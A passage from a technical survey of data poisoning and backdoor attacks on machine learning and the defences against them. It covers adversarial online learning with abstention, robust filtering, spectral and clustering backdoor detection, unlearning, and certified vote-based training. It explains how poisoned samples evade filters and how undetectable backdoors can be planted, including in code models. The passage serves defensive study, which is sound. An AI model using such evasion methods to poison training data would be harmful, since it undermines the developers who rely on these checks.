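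The company can divide the scale into a million equal cells and run weighted majority on the cut-offs at their edges. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret against the best of these cut-offs is at most 263. The best cut-off on the whole real line may lie inside a cell, but it disagrees with the cell's edge only on readings within that cell. Each reading falls in a given cell with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of readings in the fullest cell is below ten. The expected regret against the best cut-off anywhere on the line is therefore below 273. If the supplier could aim 100 times more finely, the company could use 100 million cells, and the bound would rise only to about 315.

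The guarantee is easy to obtain if the assumption holds. Random jitter in a sensor might justify it, but the assumption fails if the supplier can enter any number in the file.

### Allowing the learner to abstain

Goel and colleagues instead let the learner decline to predict. An adversary mixes any number of its own inputs into a stream of independent genuine ones, and the learner never finds out which are which. A wrong prediction always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine. For the company, abstaining could mean sending the batch to an inspector. All labels must be true, even those on the adversary's inputs, so this adversary is much weaker than one who writes the reports.

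Suppose the company knows how genuine readings are distributed. At any time, it knows that the cut-off lies within some stretch of the scale, and it knows every label outside that stretch. While a genuine reading has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the stretch, the learner always predicts. It picks the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of the stretch, so each mistake at least halves the stretch's probability. The probability falls below 1 in 10,000 after at most 14 mistakes, and the learner then abstains on every reading in the stretch. Over 10,000 rounds, it abstains on at most one genuine batch on average. The supplier can keep sending midpoints, but the learner abstains on them without penalty.

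For richer classes, Goel and colleagues measure uncertainty by the probability that the remaining rules can label k fresh genuine inputs in every possible way. Their learner starts with k equal to the VC dimension d and works down, with a separate allowance of mistakes for each k, so the total is of order d² ln T. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines the measures for all k in one weighted sum, which removes a factor of d. For any β > 0, its learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and wastes at most 2T/β abstentions on average. For linear rules on ten inputs, where d is 11, setting β to 10,000 gives at most 352 mistakes and two wasted abstentions on average in 10,000 rounds.

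The number of errors grows much faster when the learner doesn't know the genuine distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that errors of order √T are unavoidable for some classes of VC dimension 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a huge tree, and each rule marks one path from the root to a leaf. In a million rounds, the adversary uses 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. Every input in a block is a random child of the same node on the true path, and only one of that node's 1,000 children continues the path. One block, chosen at random, is genuine, but the learner cannot tell which from the stream. Each abstention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wasted. Predicting "not on the path" has the same chance of being wrong until the right child appears, and in more than a third of the blocks it never does. The learner can expect at least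 about 368 errors. If it knew the genuine distribution, Blanchard and colleagues' bound would limit it to at most 48 mistakes and two wasted abstentions.

Upper bounds for this harder case improved quickly in 2026. Edelman and Goel reached a total of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, for linear rules on two inputs. Yu and Blanchard reached T^(3/4) for every class of finite VC dimension against an oblivious adversary. Blanchard and colleagues then lowered this to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better in general. A developer can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, with mistakes of order T^α and wasted abstentions of order dT^(1−α). With d = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, that could mean 1,000 of each or, as a hospital might well prefer, 100 mistakes and 10,000 wasted abstentions.

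Against an adaptive adversary, the guarantees cover only classes with additional structure. Linear rules on p inputs qualify, but the bound on wasted abstentions contains a factor of p⁵(ln T)⁵, where T is the number of rounds. For ten inputs and an even trade-off, ignoring constants, this bound exceeds T until T reaches about 10^28. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against such an adversary.

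Abstention helps partly because of how the model counts errors. Edelman and Goel note that earlier work proved that linear rules in two variables cannot be learned robustly when an attacker adds correctly labelled samples to cause an error on one chosen input. In the stream model, an attacker who uses thousands of samples to cause that error adds only one to the total, so a small number of total errors does not protect against targeted poisoning.

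### What the learners cost to compute

Halving and weighted majority update every rule in every round, so their running time grows with the number of rules, N, even though the regret bound grows only with ln N. Updating every rule is easy for 1,025 cut-offs but impossible for the 10^41 ways in which a linear rule on 20 inputs can split 1,000 records.

An ERM oracle, which finds the best rule in hindsight, doesn't remove this problem in general. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) constructs a problem with N rules on which no learner with an expected running time well below √N can get its average regret per round under one half. On this instance, the oracle only returns options that the learner has already included in its query, so the learner still has to search for the good ones itself. √N is on the order of a million steps for 10^12 rules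 and more than 10^20 steps for 10^41 rules. The instance is artificial, however, and a class with helpful structure may be much easier.

Goel and colleagues note that smoothed adversaries allow computationally efficient algorithms. Abstention with a known distribution is harder to carry out because the learner needs exact probabilities for large groups of inputs. Edelman and Goel estimate that the obvious way of computing these from samples would require a number of samples on the order of T raised to a power proportional to d. For linear rules on ten inputs and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^44 samples, ignoring constants.

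### Keeping a random sample of the stream

A company that can't store the whole stream might keep a random sample and train on it later. With a stream, unlike a fixed data set, the adversary may see which records the company has kept so far and choose the next record based on them.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe a simple attack on a company that keeps each record with a fixed probability. The supplier first sends the midpoint of the scale. If the company keeps it, all later readings will be higher, and if not, they will be lower. The supplier then keeps sending the midpoint of the range that remains. At the end, the company's sample consists of exactly the lowest readings in the stream. If every batch was fine, a cut-off just above the highest reading in the sample has no training errors but is wrong about every record the company didn't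 keep.

Repeated halving needs one more binary digit for each record. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) describes a better version, which sends a reading near the top of the range. The company rejects most records, and each rejection now removes only a thin slice of the range. Even so, the attack on a stream of 10,000 records needs about 10^221 possible readings, or more than 700 binary digits per reading.

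With ordinary precision, a larger sample is enough. The standard way to keep a fixed number k of records is reservoir sampling. The company stores the first k and then keeps the i-th record with probability k/i, in place of a randomly chosen old one. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that, whatever an adversary who watches does, the sample gives the right share for every set in a collection R, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, if

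k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε².

For each cut-off, let R contain the set of records that it mislabels. With 1,025 cut-offs and both ε and δ at 0.05, about 8,500 records are enough to estimate every cut-off's error on the stream to within 5 percentage points, even if the stream has a billion records. Against an adversary who can't watch, the formula is the same except for constants and the replacement of ln|R|, which is 6.9 here, with the VC dimension, which is 1 for these cut-offs.

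The proof relies on the sampler tossing its coin after the adversary has committed to a record. For any one set, consider the gap between its share of the sample and its share of the stream. When suitably scaled, this gap has an expected change of zero, whatever the adversary sends. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and Dogariu and Yu explain how an inequality for martingales keeps the final gap small. Applying the inequality to every set in R at once introduces the term ln|R|.

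Alon and colleagues showed that the Littlestone dimension can replace ln|R| up to constants. A sample can therefore resist a watching adversary for exactly those classes that are learnable online. This excludes cut-offs on the real line, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite. A company can also avoid the larger sample by hiding which records it keeps until the stream ends, though models that it trains on the sample and releases before then might reveal some of them.

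### Training on one task after another

Developers often train a neural network on one data set, or task, after another without keeping the old data, which is called continual learning. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who can reach only one task's data. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when a model can still converge to the right parameters if the adversary poisons K of T tasks. They consider methods that fit each new data set with a penalty for moving away from the previous model.

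They prove that no penalty can guarantee convergence in general if the adversary poisons a fixed fraction of the tasks and shifts their data in a consistent direction. The learner can't distinguish such a shift from a genuine change in the data. Convergence can also fail if the poison is zero-mean noise whose size grows at least in proportion to T.

If the number of poisoned tasks K stays fixed as the total number of tasks T grows, the learner can check each task against the one before. A large jump in the parameters could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier poison, so Hu and Duan compute a score from the last two updates that cancels the influence of everything earlier. When the score is too high, the learner undoes both updates. For linear regression, the expected squared error in the parameters is then at most of order K²/(δT), where δ is the allowed probability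 of a false alarm. With ten poisoned tasks instead of one, the learner needs a hundred times as many tasks to reach the same bound. The theorem assumes that the adversary changes only labels, that all tasks share the same true parameters, and that the tasks together carry enough information about every parameter.

Rejecting tasks does not help when the adversary poisons nearly all of them. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty separately for each direction in the data, so that the adversary gains less by concentrating on the most sensitive one. Their method assumes that the noise is limited in size and averages zero. They prove that it converges faster than a standard penalty, but only for linear regression in a special case where the same directions need protection throughout.

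They also tested the check on image classifiers, poisoning 10 of 100 tasks at random. It flagged every poisoned task, both when they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network and when they trained a smaller network from scratch. With the pretrained network, accuracy stayed fairly steady under attack even without the defence, so a developer watching only accuracy could have missed the poisoning. A method that stores some old examples and mixes them into later training held up better than the standard penalty against these occasional attacks, but did worse when the adversary added noise to nearly every task. The detector in these tests compared each score with a recent average, whereas the theorem uses a threshold calculated for linear regression, so there is no proof for the neural networks that poison below the detector's limit is harmless.

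## Removing poisoned samples before and after training

Many developers have the whole training set before they start, so they can look for poisoned samples and delete them. The food company used a nearest-neighbour filter for this, but the supplier got past it by putting all 50 forgeries in one place. For the simpler problem of estimating an average, one filter provably limits the damage however the adversary arranges the bad points. Several filters for training data apply the same idea to neural networks, where the proof's assumptions may not hold.

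### Estimating an average in many dimensions

Suppose a data set has 10,000 points with 100 coordinates each. 9,000 of the points are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction. An adversary puts the other 1,000 in a single spot, 10 units from the origin along the first axis.

An honest point is also about 10 units from the centre, because its squared distance is a sum of 100 terms that average 1 each, so a filter that deletes unusually distant points would miss the poisoned ones. But together the poisoned points move the sample mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1, whereas chance alone would move it by about 0.1. They also raise the variance along the first axis from 1 to 9.9, with 0.9 coming from the honest points and 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 from the gap between the two groups.

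Bad points can't shift the mean much without raising the variance. If a share η of the points moves the mean by s, those points must lie about s/η away on average in the direction of the shift, which adds about s²/η to the variance in that direction. The filter that Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* uses this fact in a loop:

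1. Compute the mean and the direction in which the points vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would show, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, delete the most extreme points in that direction and go back to step 1.

In the example, the loop selects the first axis, where the bad points are 9 units from the sample mean. Deleting every point more than 5 units from the mean along this axis removes all 1,000 bad points and, on average, less than one honest point. The largest variance drops to about 1.2, which is normal for 9,000 honest points in 100 dimensions, and the loop stops.

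A more careful adversary could put the 1,000 points only 1.5 units out. The variance on that axis would then be about 1.1, too low to trigger the filter, but the mean would move by only 0.15. To escape the filter, the adversary has to reduce the damage by more than five sixths.

The filter deletes some honest points too, so the proof has to show that it deletes more bad ones. For Gaussian data, theory limits the share of honest points beyond any given distance. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the variance is too high, then beyond some distance the dataset has at least four times as many points as that limit allows. Fewer than a third of the points the filter deletes beyond that distance are honest, so each pass brings the dataset closer to the honest sample.

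If the developer doesn't know how quickly honest points become rarer farther from the mean, the filter can delete each point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction. In the example, the bad points account for 81,000 of the total squared distance of 99,000. With probability at least 2/3, this version keeps at least 1 − 6η of the original honest sample, or 94 percent if η is 1 percent.

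A simpler method is to take the median of each coordinate separately. This works well against the original attack, with an error of 0.14. But the adversary can move the 1,000 points to the spot where every coordinate is 1, which is also 10 units from the centre. Each of the 100 medians is then off by 0.14, for a total error of 1.4, which is worse than the plain mean's error of 1. With 10,000 coordinates, the same attack would push the median off by 14. The filter's error doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, because it can detect outliers along the diagonal as easily as along an axis.

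For Gaussian data with a corruption rate of η, the filter's error is of order η√(log(1/η)), given on the order of d/η² samples in d dimensions. No method can get below order η. The Tukey median reaches that order, but computing it is NP-hard, and the standard alternative checks a number of directions that grows exponentially with the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane report that, under bounded contamination, a statistical query algorithm, which uses only averages over the sample, needs more than polynomial time to improve on the filter's order of error. The filter's extra factor is small, since √(ln(1/η)) is about 1.5 at a corruption rate of 10 percent and 3.7 at one in a million.

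The filter is fast because each pass computes only one mean and one direction of greatest variance, and the randomised version usually finishes in a few passes on real data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced the method. In tests reported in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the filter's error stayed almost level as the dimension rose into the hundreds, while the error of earlier methods kept growing.

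These methods require knowing roughly how much the honest data vary. If the developer knows only that their variance is at most σ² in every direction, the best possible error is of order σ√η, or about 0.32σ when 10 percent of the samples are poisoned. If the honest data naturally vary a lot in some direction, the filter may delete honest points there.

### Filtering gradients during training

Training also depends on averages. For each sample, the learner computes a gradient, which lists how much the model's loss (its error score on that sample) would change with a slight change in each parameter. It then repeatedly moves the parameters against the average gradient until that average is close to zero.

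If poisoned samples keep the model at the wrong parameters, their gradients must cancel those of the honest samples. At a corruption rate of 1 percent, the average poisoned gradient must be 99 times as large as the average honest one and point in the opposite direction. In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues look for this imbalance. They train a model as usual, compute each sample's gradient, find the direction in which the gradients vary most, delete the most extreme samples in that direction, and train again.

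They prove that if the honest gradients' variance is at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters, then with probability at least 9/10 the honest data's average gradient at the final model is at most of order σ√η. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the loss has a single valley, as it does for many linear models, the final model is close to the best one. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the honest data's average gradient is small, which can also be true of a bad model.

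The experiments used linear models. One was a spam filter with 5,116 inputs, trained on 4,137 emails, which had an error of 3 percent without poison. With 1 percent poison, the worst attack raised SEVER's error to 7.3 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for the other defences. The theorem for this kind of model doesn't explain the result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires d/η samples, where d is the number of inputs and η is the poisoned fraction of the data. For this filter, that is about 510,000 samples, and the theorem allows an excess loss of η^(1/4), or 0.32.

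With 3 percent of the samples poisoned, SEVER's error stayed below 7 percent on 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5 percent on one of the other six. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the filter missed some poisoned emails because the model at first classified them correctly, which made their gradients zero. After two rounds of deletion had removed the other poisoned emails, the model began to misclassify the remaining ones, and their scores rose sharply. A third round brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4 percent or less.

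Another experiment tested the defences on predicting the activity of drug molecules, with 3,084 training samples to which the attack added a further 10 percent. SEVER's squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences. Those defences deleted samples with a large loss or an unusual distance from the mean, and most of them did worse than deleting nothing.

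A filter can raise the corruption rate. If it deletes a share r of the whole file and catches a share b of the poisoned samples, the corruption rate changes from η to η(1 − b)/(1 − r). For example, deleting 20 percent of the file while catching 10 percent of the poisoned samples raises the rate from 10 percent to 11.3 percent. A filter helps only if it deletes a larger share of the poisoned samples than of the whole file.

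### Looking for backdoors inside a network

Lu (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, reports that neural networks seem to withstand general damage better than linear models do. Much of the work on cleaning their training data has been about backdoors, against which gradient filtering is less useful. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that such methods did not reliably detect backdoor samples. This is probably because a network that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned samples well, so their gradients are small.

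Tran and colleagues instead filtered images using a network's internal values. A network turns an image into a list of numbers at each layer, and the lists from late layers, called representations, reflect the features it uses to choose a label. Their procedure first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it finds the direction in which the representations of images with that label vary most. It then deletes the images that are most extreme along that direction, 1.5 times as many as the developer thinks an adversary could have poisoned, and trains a new network from scratch.

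They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. To plant a backdoor, they added a small mark to images from one class, such as cars, and labelled them as another, such as cats. With 250 or 500 of these images in the target class, the mark changed the network's answer in 74 to almost 100 percent of tests. After filtering and retraining, this rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 92 to 93 percent. In the worst run, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working. The filter failed on raw pixels because images within a class already differ so much from one another.

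The theorem behind the method requires the two groups' average representations to be at least √(6/η) standard deviations apart, where η is now the fraction of one label's samples that are poisoned. This is 7.7 standard deviations at 10 percent, 24 at 1 percent and 77 at 0.1 percent. The guarantee may therefore not cover a small attack, even if the network represents the poisoned images quite differently from clean ones.

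Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compressed each sample's values in the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers. They then clustered the samples under each label with a standard method that always produces two groups. On handwritten digits with 10 percent poison, this separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent when clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of traffic signs or on a set of film reviews, where the trigger was the made-up word "travelerthehorse".

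Because the method always produces two clusters, the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean classes split anywhere from about evenly to 70/30, so deleting the smaller cluster from each class could remove 30 percent or more of the clean data. Chen and colleagues also scored how well separated the two clusters were, with higher scores meaning more distinct clusters. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

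Their most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and then use it to label that cluster. If the cluster is clean, the new model's labels mostly match the existing ones. If the cluster consists of stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new model mostly labels them as stop signs. They divided the number of samples that kept their label by the number that the new model gave the most common other label. This ratio was at least 3.5 for every clean cluster and at most 0.13 for every poisoned one. The disadvantage is that each suspect cluster requires training another model.

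These results come from small data sets in which the adversary usually poisoned 5 to 33 percent of a class. Subtler triggers are harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10, clustering separates poisoned from clean samples poorly. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the 2018 method of Tran and colleagues to models of program code, where every attack tested succeeded 100 percent of the time, even at a 1 percent poisoning rate. The published success on images with 5 or 10 percent poison is therefore weak evidence about whether default settings would catch a working attack on another kind of model.

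Poisoned samples designed to look ordinary can pass a known filter. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) even bypassed leading defences without tailoring the attack to any one of them.

### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem is more fundamental than the flaws of any particular filter. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The poisoned images were still plausible pictures of cats and kept their original, correct labels. A network trained on the modified collection was more likely to classify any picture containing a hat as "cat".

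They also found a trigger that occurs naturally in the ImageNet data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Other researchers had found that adding antlers has the same effect for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10.

From these examples, they conclude that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Suppose two developers receive identical datasets containing many images of cats in hats. One dataset comes from cat owners who like hats and the other from an adversary. A filter that uses only the data must delete the same images in both cases. Deleting the images of cats in hats would discard honest data in the first case, and keeping them would miss the attack in the second.

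The reasoning is sound when the two files could be identical, but in many attacks they couldn't be. Honest workers sometimes mislabel stop signs, but they rarely mislabel only the ones with sticky notes on them. The 2018 filters worked against attacks like this, where a trusted person could also have spotted the false labels. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the hats, but a record of who supplied each image might.

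*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) partly tests the argument. It looked for triggers that already worked on normally trained networks, added them to images, and ran activation clustering on sets with and without those images. The scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets containing triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues would predict this result if natural triggers resemble real features of the target class. But the networks had not been trained on the images with triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how well clustering would clean a poisoned training set.

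A developer may also not care whether a trigger was planted deliberately or arose by accident. A warehouse robot that mistakes anything near a tennis ball for a tennis ball is unsafe either way. Deleting every image with a tennis ball would be a poor remedy, though, because the robot has to recognise real tennis balls.

Khaddaj and colleagues classify existing defences by what each one assumes. The first four rows below follow their classification, and the last is their own proposal.

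| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate inside the network | The adversary designs samples that overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The trigger is a large, ordinary object such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples don't help the model on clean data | The poisoned samples have correct labels |
| Useful features occur in more samples than the adversary can poison | Some useful features are rare |
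| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | A natural feature is stronger |

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" defines a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. Measuring this for a red square planted in 1 percent of CIFAR-10 took 100,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. The paper's practical filter approximates strength with less computation, finds the samples that share the strongest feature, and deletes them. The paper proves that the filter works if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and reports good results against standard attacks.

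The assumption is reasonable, because a natural feature stronger than the planted one would itself make a better trigger. However, even a clean data set has a strongest feature, so a developer who runs this filter without other evidence of an attack may delete the examples from which the model learns most.

### Undoing the damage after training

If a developer discovers poisoned samples only after training and can identify all of them, they can delete them and retrain from scratch, so that the new model never trains on poisoned data. This takes as much compute as the original training run, and more if the developer missed some samples and has to start again. The filters above also require retraining. The method of Tran and colleagues trains two networks, and four rounds of SEVER train five models, including the final one.

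Machine unlearning aims to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as though it had never seen the listed samples. Pawelczyk, Di, Lu and colleagues titled their 2025 paper on this *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. Backdoors are likely to be hard to remove this way because many unlearning methods continue training on the remaining data, which don't contain the trigger, so the training does little to change the model's response to it.

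Still, a developer who knows the correct labels can repair a poisoned model. Chen and colleagues relabelled the poisoned digits correctly and continued training on those digits alone. This took 14 passes over the relabelled digits, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data set. The model's error rate in each class was between 31 and 35 percent before the repair and at most 1.6 percent afterwards. Relabelled images, unlike clean ones, contain the trigger, so training on them directly teaches the model to ignore it.

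This repair was possible because clustering had found nearly all the poisoned digits and each had an obvious correct label. It wouldn't help with cats in hats, whose labels are already correct. A developer who has found only some of the poisoned samples but has worked out the trigger can try the same approach by adding the trigger to clean images with correct labels.

After any repair short of retraining, the developer should test the trigger itself, since accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal a backdoor.

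### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A developer who receives a finished model from someone else may have no training data to clean, and inspecting the model may not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that an adversary can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honest one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a developer can sometimes remove the effect of such a backdoor anyway.

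Their approach is inspired by random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets one work out the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. For example, suppose each input is a string of bits, and its true label is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of 1s. The developer doesn't know which positions count. The model is right on 99 percent of random strings but wrong whenever the string contains the trigger.

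To label a string x, the developer draws a random string r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The developer then has the model label r and the flipped string, and answers 1 if the two labels differ. If both labels are right, so is the answer, because the effect of r on the two labels cancels out. Each string on its own is completely random, even if x contains many triggers, so the model mislabels each only 1 percent of the time, and the combined answer is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. If the developer repeats this with 11 different random strings and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in 100 million.

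The developer never learns whether the model had a backdoor, and doesn't need to see its code or parameters. Each prediction takes 22 queries instead of one.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the method depends on the true labels following a rule of this kind. It works however the adversary built the model, as long as the model is accurate on random inputs, which the developer can check. But nobody knows how to work out what a photograph shows from the labels of two images that look like random noise. An image classifier would probably also be useless on such images, since it wasn't trained on them. For now, the approach suits mathematical functions better than photographs or text.

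### Deciding how much to remove

A developer filtering a training set can start from the largest number of samples the adversary could have poisoned. The full number has to apply to each label, since the adversary may put all the poisoned samples under one label. In the earlier fine-tuning set of 2,000 samples, one hostile contributor could supply 100. If there are two labels with 1,000 samples each, up to 10 percent of one label could be poisoned.

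Following Tran and colleagues, the developer would delete 150 samples from each label, or 300 in total. Even if the filter catches all 100 poisoned samples, it also deletes 200 of the 1,900 clean ones, or 10.5 percent. The loss is larger with more labels. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, deleting 750 from each of the ten labels removes at least 7,000 clean images, or 14 percent. If comparing the contributors' files already suggests that one of them is the likely source, deleting that person's 100 samples removes less clean data than filtering everyone's.

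A developer who can't bound the number of poisoned samples has no good way to choose what share of the samples to remove. Most of the regression defences that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reviewed assume that the developer knows how many samples are poisoned, and a wrong estimate can harm the model whether or not the data contain poison. It is better to run the filter at several shares and compare the results than to trust one.

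If a filter deletes more samples than the adversary could have poisoned, at least the excess must be honest data. To estimate the actual loss, the developer can have a trusted person verify 100 randomly chosen samples before filtering. If the filter then deletes 12 of the honest ones, it deletes about 12 percent of honest data, give or take 6 points. The developer should also check which honest samples are deleted, because a filter that targets unusual samples tends to remove rare but genuine cases. That 12 percent could include nearly every sample in an uncommon dialect or from an unusual machine.

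The developer can test how much poison the filter catches by planting their own backdoor samples in a copy of the data. In the example, the filter deletes 15 percent of the set, so it has to catch more than 15 percent of the planted samples to do better than random deletion. It also has to catch enough of them that the planted trigger stops working after retraining. Passing this test doesn't prove that the filter would catch a different trigger, but failing it is good evidence that the filter isn't working.

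Several other signs suggest that a filter has failed:

- Another round of filtering turns up a new group of samples with very high scores, as happened with the poisoned spam.
- A model trained without the deleted samples gives most of them the labels they already had, which means that they were probably honest.
- Accuracy on a trusted test set falls, either overall or for one group of inputs.
- The result changes sharply when the developer deletes slightly more or slightly fewer samples.

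If the planted trigger still works whatever share of the samples the developer deletes, up to the most they can spare, more filtering is unlikely to help. The developer can then drop the least trusted sources altogether, or use a training method that limits how much any one sample can change the model.

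## Limiting each sample's influence and certifying predictions

A developer who can't find the poisoned samples can train in a way that stops a small number of them from changing the prediction. Several of these methods also produce a certificate, which is a proof that, for one trained system and one input, no poisoning within a stated limit changes the prediction.

### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

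In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into parts, train one model on each part, and take a vote among the models' predictions. They assign each sample to a part using a hash of its content, so adding or deleting a sample doesn't move any others. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values modulo the number of parts. If they instead assigned samples to parts in rotation, following file order, inserting one at the top would move every later sample to a different part. Each model's training also has to be repeatable, so they sort the samples within each part and fix the random seed.

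MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, which can be split into 1,200 parts of about 50. Suppose that for one test image, 800 of the models trained on these parts vote "7", 250 vote "1" and the other 150 votes are scattered among other digits. Inserting or deleting a sample changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, it turns a vote for 7 into a vote for 1, which narrows the lead of 550 by two. After 275 such changes, the vote is tied at 525 each. Ties go to the smaller label, so 1 would win and the certificate covers only 274 changes. If the runner-up were 9, 7 would win the tie and the certificate would cover 275.

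Replacing a sample counts as two changes because it deletes the old sample from one part and inserts a new one, usually in another part, so it can change two votes. The 274 insertions or deletions therefore amount to 137 replacements, or 0.23 percent of the training set.

The certificate also applies when the training file is already poisoned. The developer counts the votes of models trained on that file. If the file is within 274 insertions and deletions of the clean one, training on the clean one would have produced the same answer.

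In the original tests on MNIST, splitting the training set into 1,200 parts gave 95.9 percent accuracy, although the individual models averaged only 77 percent. The median certificate was 448, meaning that half of all test images were classified correctly and would remain so after any 448 insertions or deletions of training samples. With 3,000 parts, the median certificate rose to 509 and accuracy fell to 93.4 percent. The small photographs of CIFAR-10 were much harder to classify. Fifty parts of 1,000 images gave 70.2 percent accuracy and a median certificate of 9, whereas the networks that Tran and colleagues trained on nearly the whole set reached 92 to 93 percent accuracy. With 250 parts, accuracy dropped to 55.7 percent and the median certificate to 5. No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, so using more parts raises this limit, but each model then learns from fewer samples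 and the votes are more divided.

If the adversary can change only labels, the developer can do much better. Levine and Feizi learned image features from all of CIFAR-10 without its labels, then trained 1,000 simple classifiers on those features, each using the labels of 50 images. Accuracy was 89 percent, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. The certificate does not hold if the adversary can change the images, because all 1,000 classifiers share the same features.

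*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced a later version that splits the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. A poisoned sample then reaches several models, but some of them usually would not have voted for the winning class even without it, so the worst case is less severe.

The developer can also divide the data by source. In the earlier fine-tuning set, twenty contributors each supplied 100 samples. If a hash assigned these samples to twenty parts, one hostile contributor's samples could reach every part, and no prediction could be certified. Putting each contributor's samples in a separate part limits a hostile contributor to one vote. A vote of 14 to 6 then withstands any three hostile contributors, whatever they submit, as long as nobody can submit under someone else's name.

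An outsider might place 300 poisoned pages among 10 million. Certifying a prediction against them requires a lead of at least 600 votes, and therefore at least 600 models. Each model would learn from fewer than 17,000 pages, far too few to train a capable language model from scratch.

### Whether any defence can tolerate more

Each part must contain enough samples for a model to learn the answer. If that takes n samples, a training set of N samples makes N/n parts, and the vote tolerates a number of poisoned samples proportional to N/n. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their n is the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict one particular input correctly with a fixed probability. Their adversary knows the honest distribution and can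 insert and delete samples. Ignoring constants, with 60,000 training samples, the prediction for an input that takes 50 samples to learn would tolerate 1,200 poisoned samples, and the prediction for one that takes 5,000 would tolerate 12.

Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for two simple tasks. In the first, each of k kinds of input has its own label, and the learner must work out which label goes with each kind. In the second, it must memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. The learner needs on the order of k samples for the first task and m for the second. An adversary who alters a fraction of the training data on the order of 1/k or 1/m, respectively, can defeat any learner that doesn't favour particular labels in advance.

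Their more general argument concerns two clean distributions that require different answers. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ samples, and an adversary who alters a fraction δ of the training data can make one look exactly like the other. These facts support the conjecture only where 1/δ samples are also enough. For classes with Gaussian inputs, Wang and colleagues likewise prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed and an attack of the corresponding size, but their theorem doesn't show that this many samples is enough.

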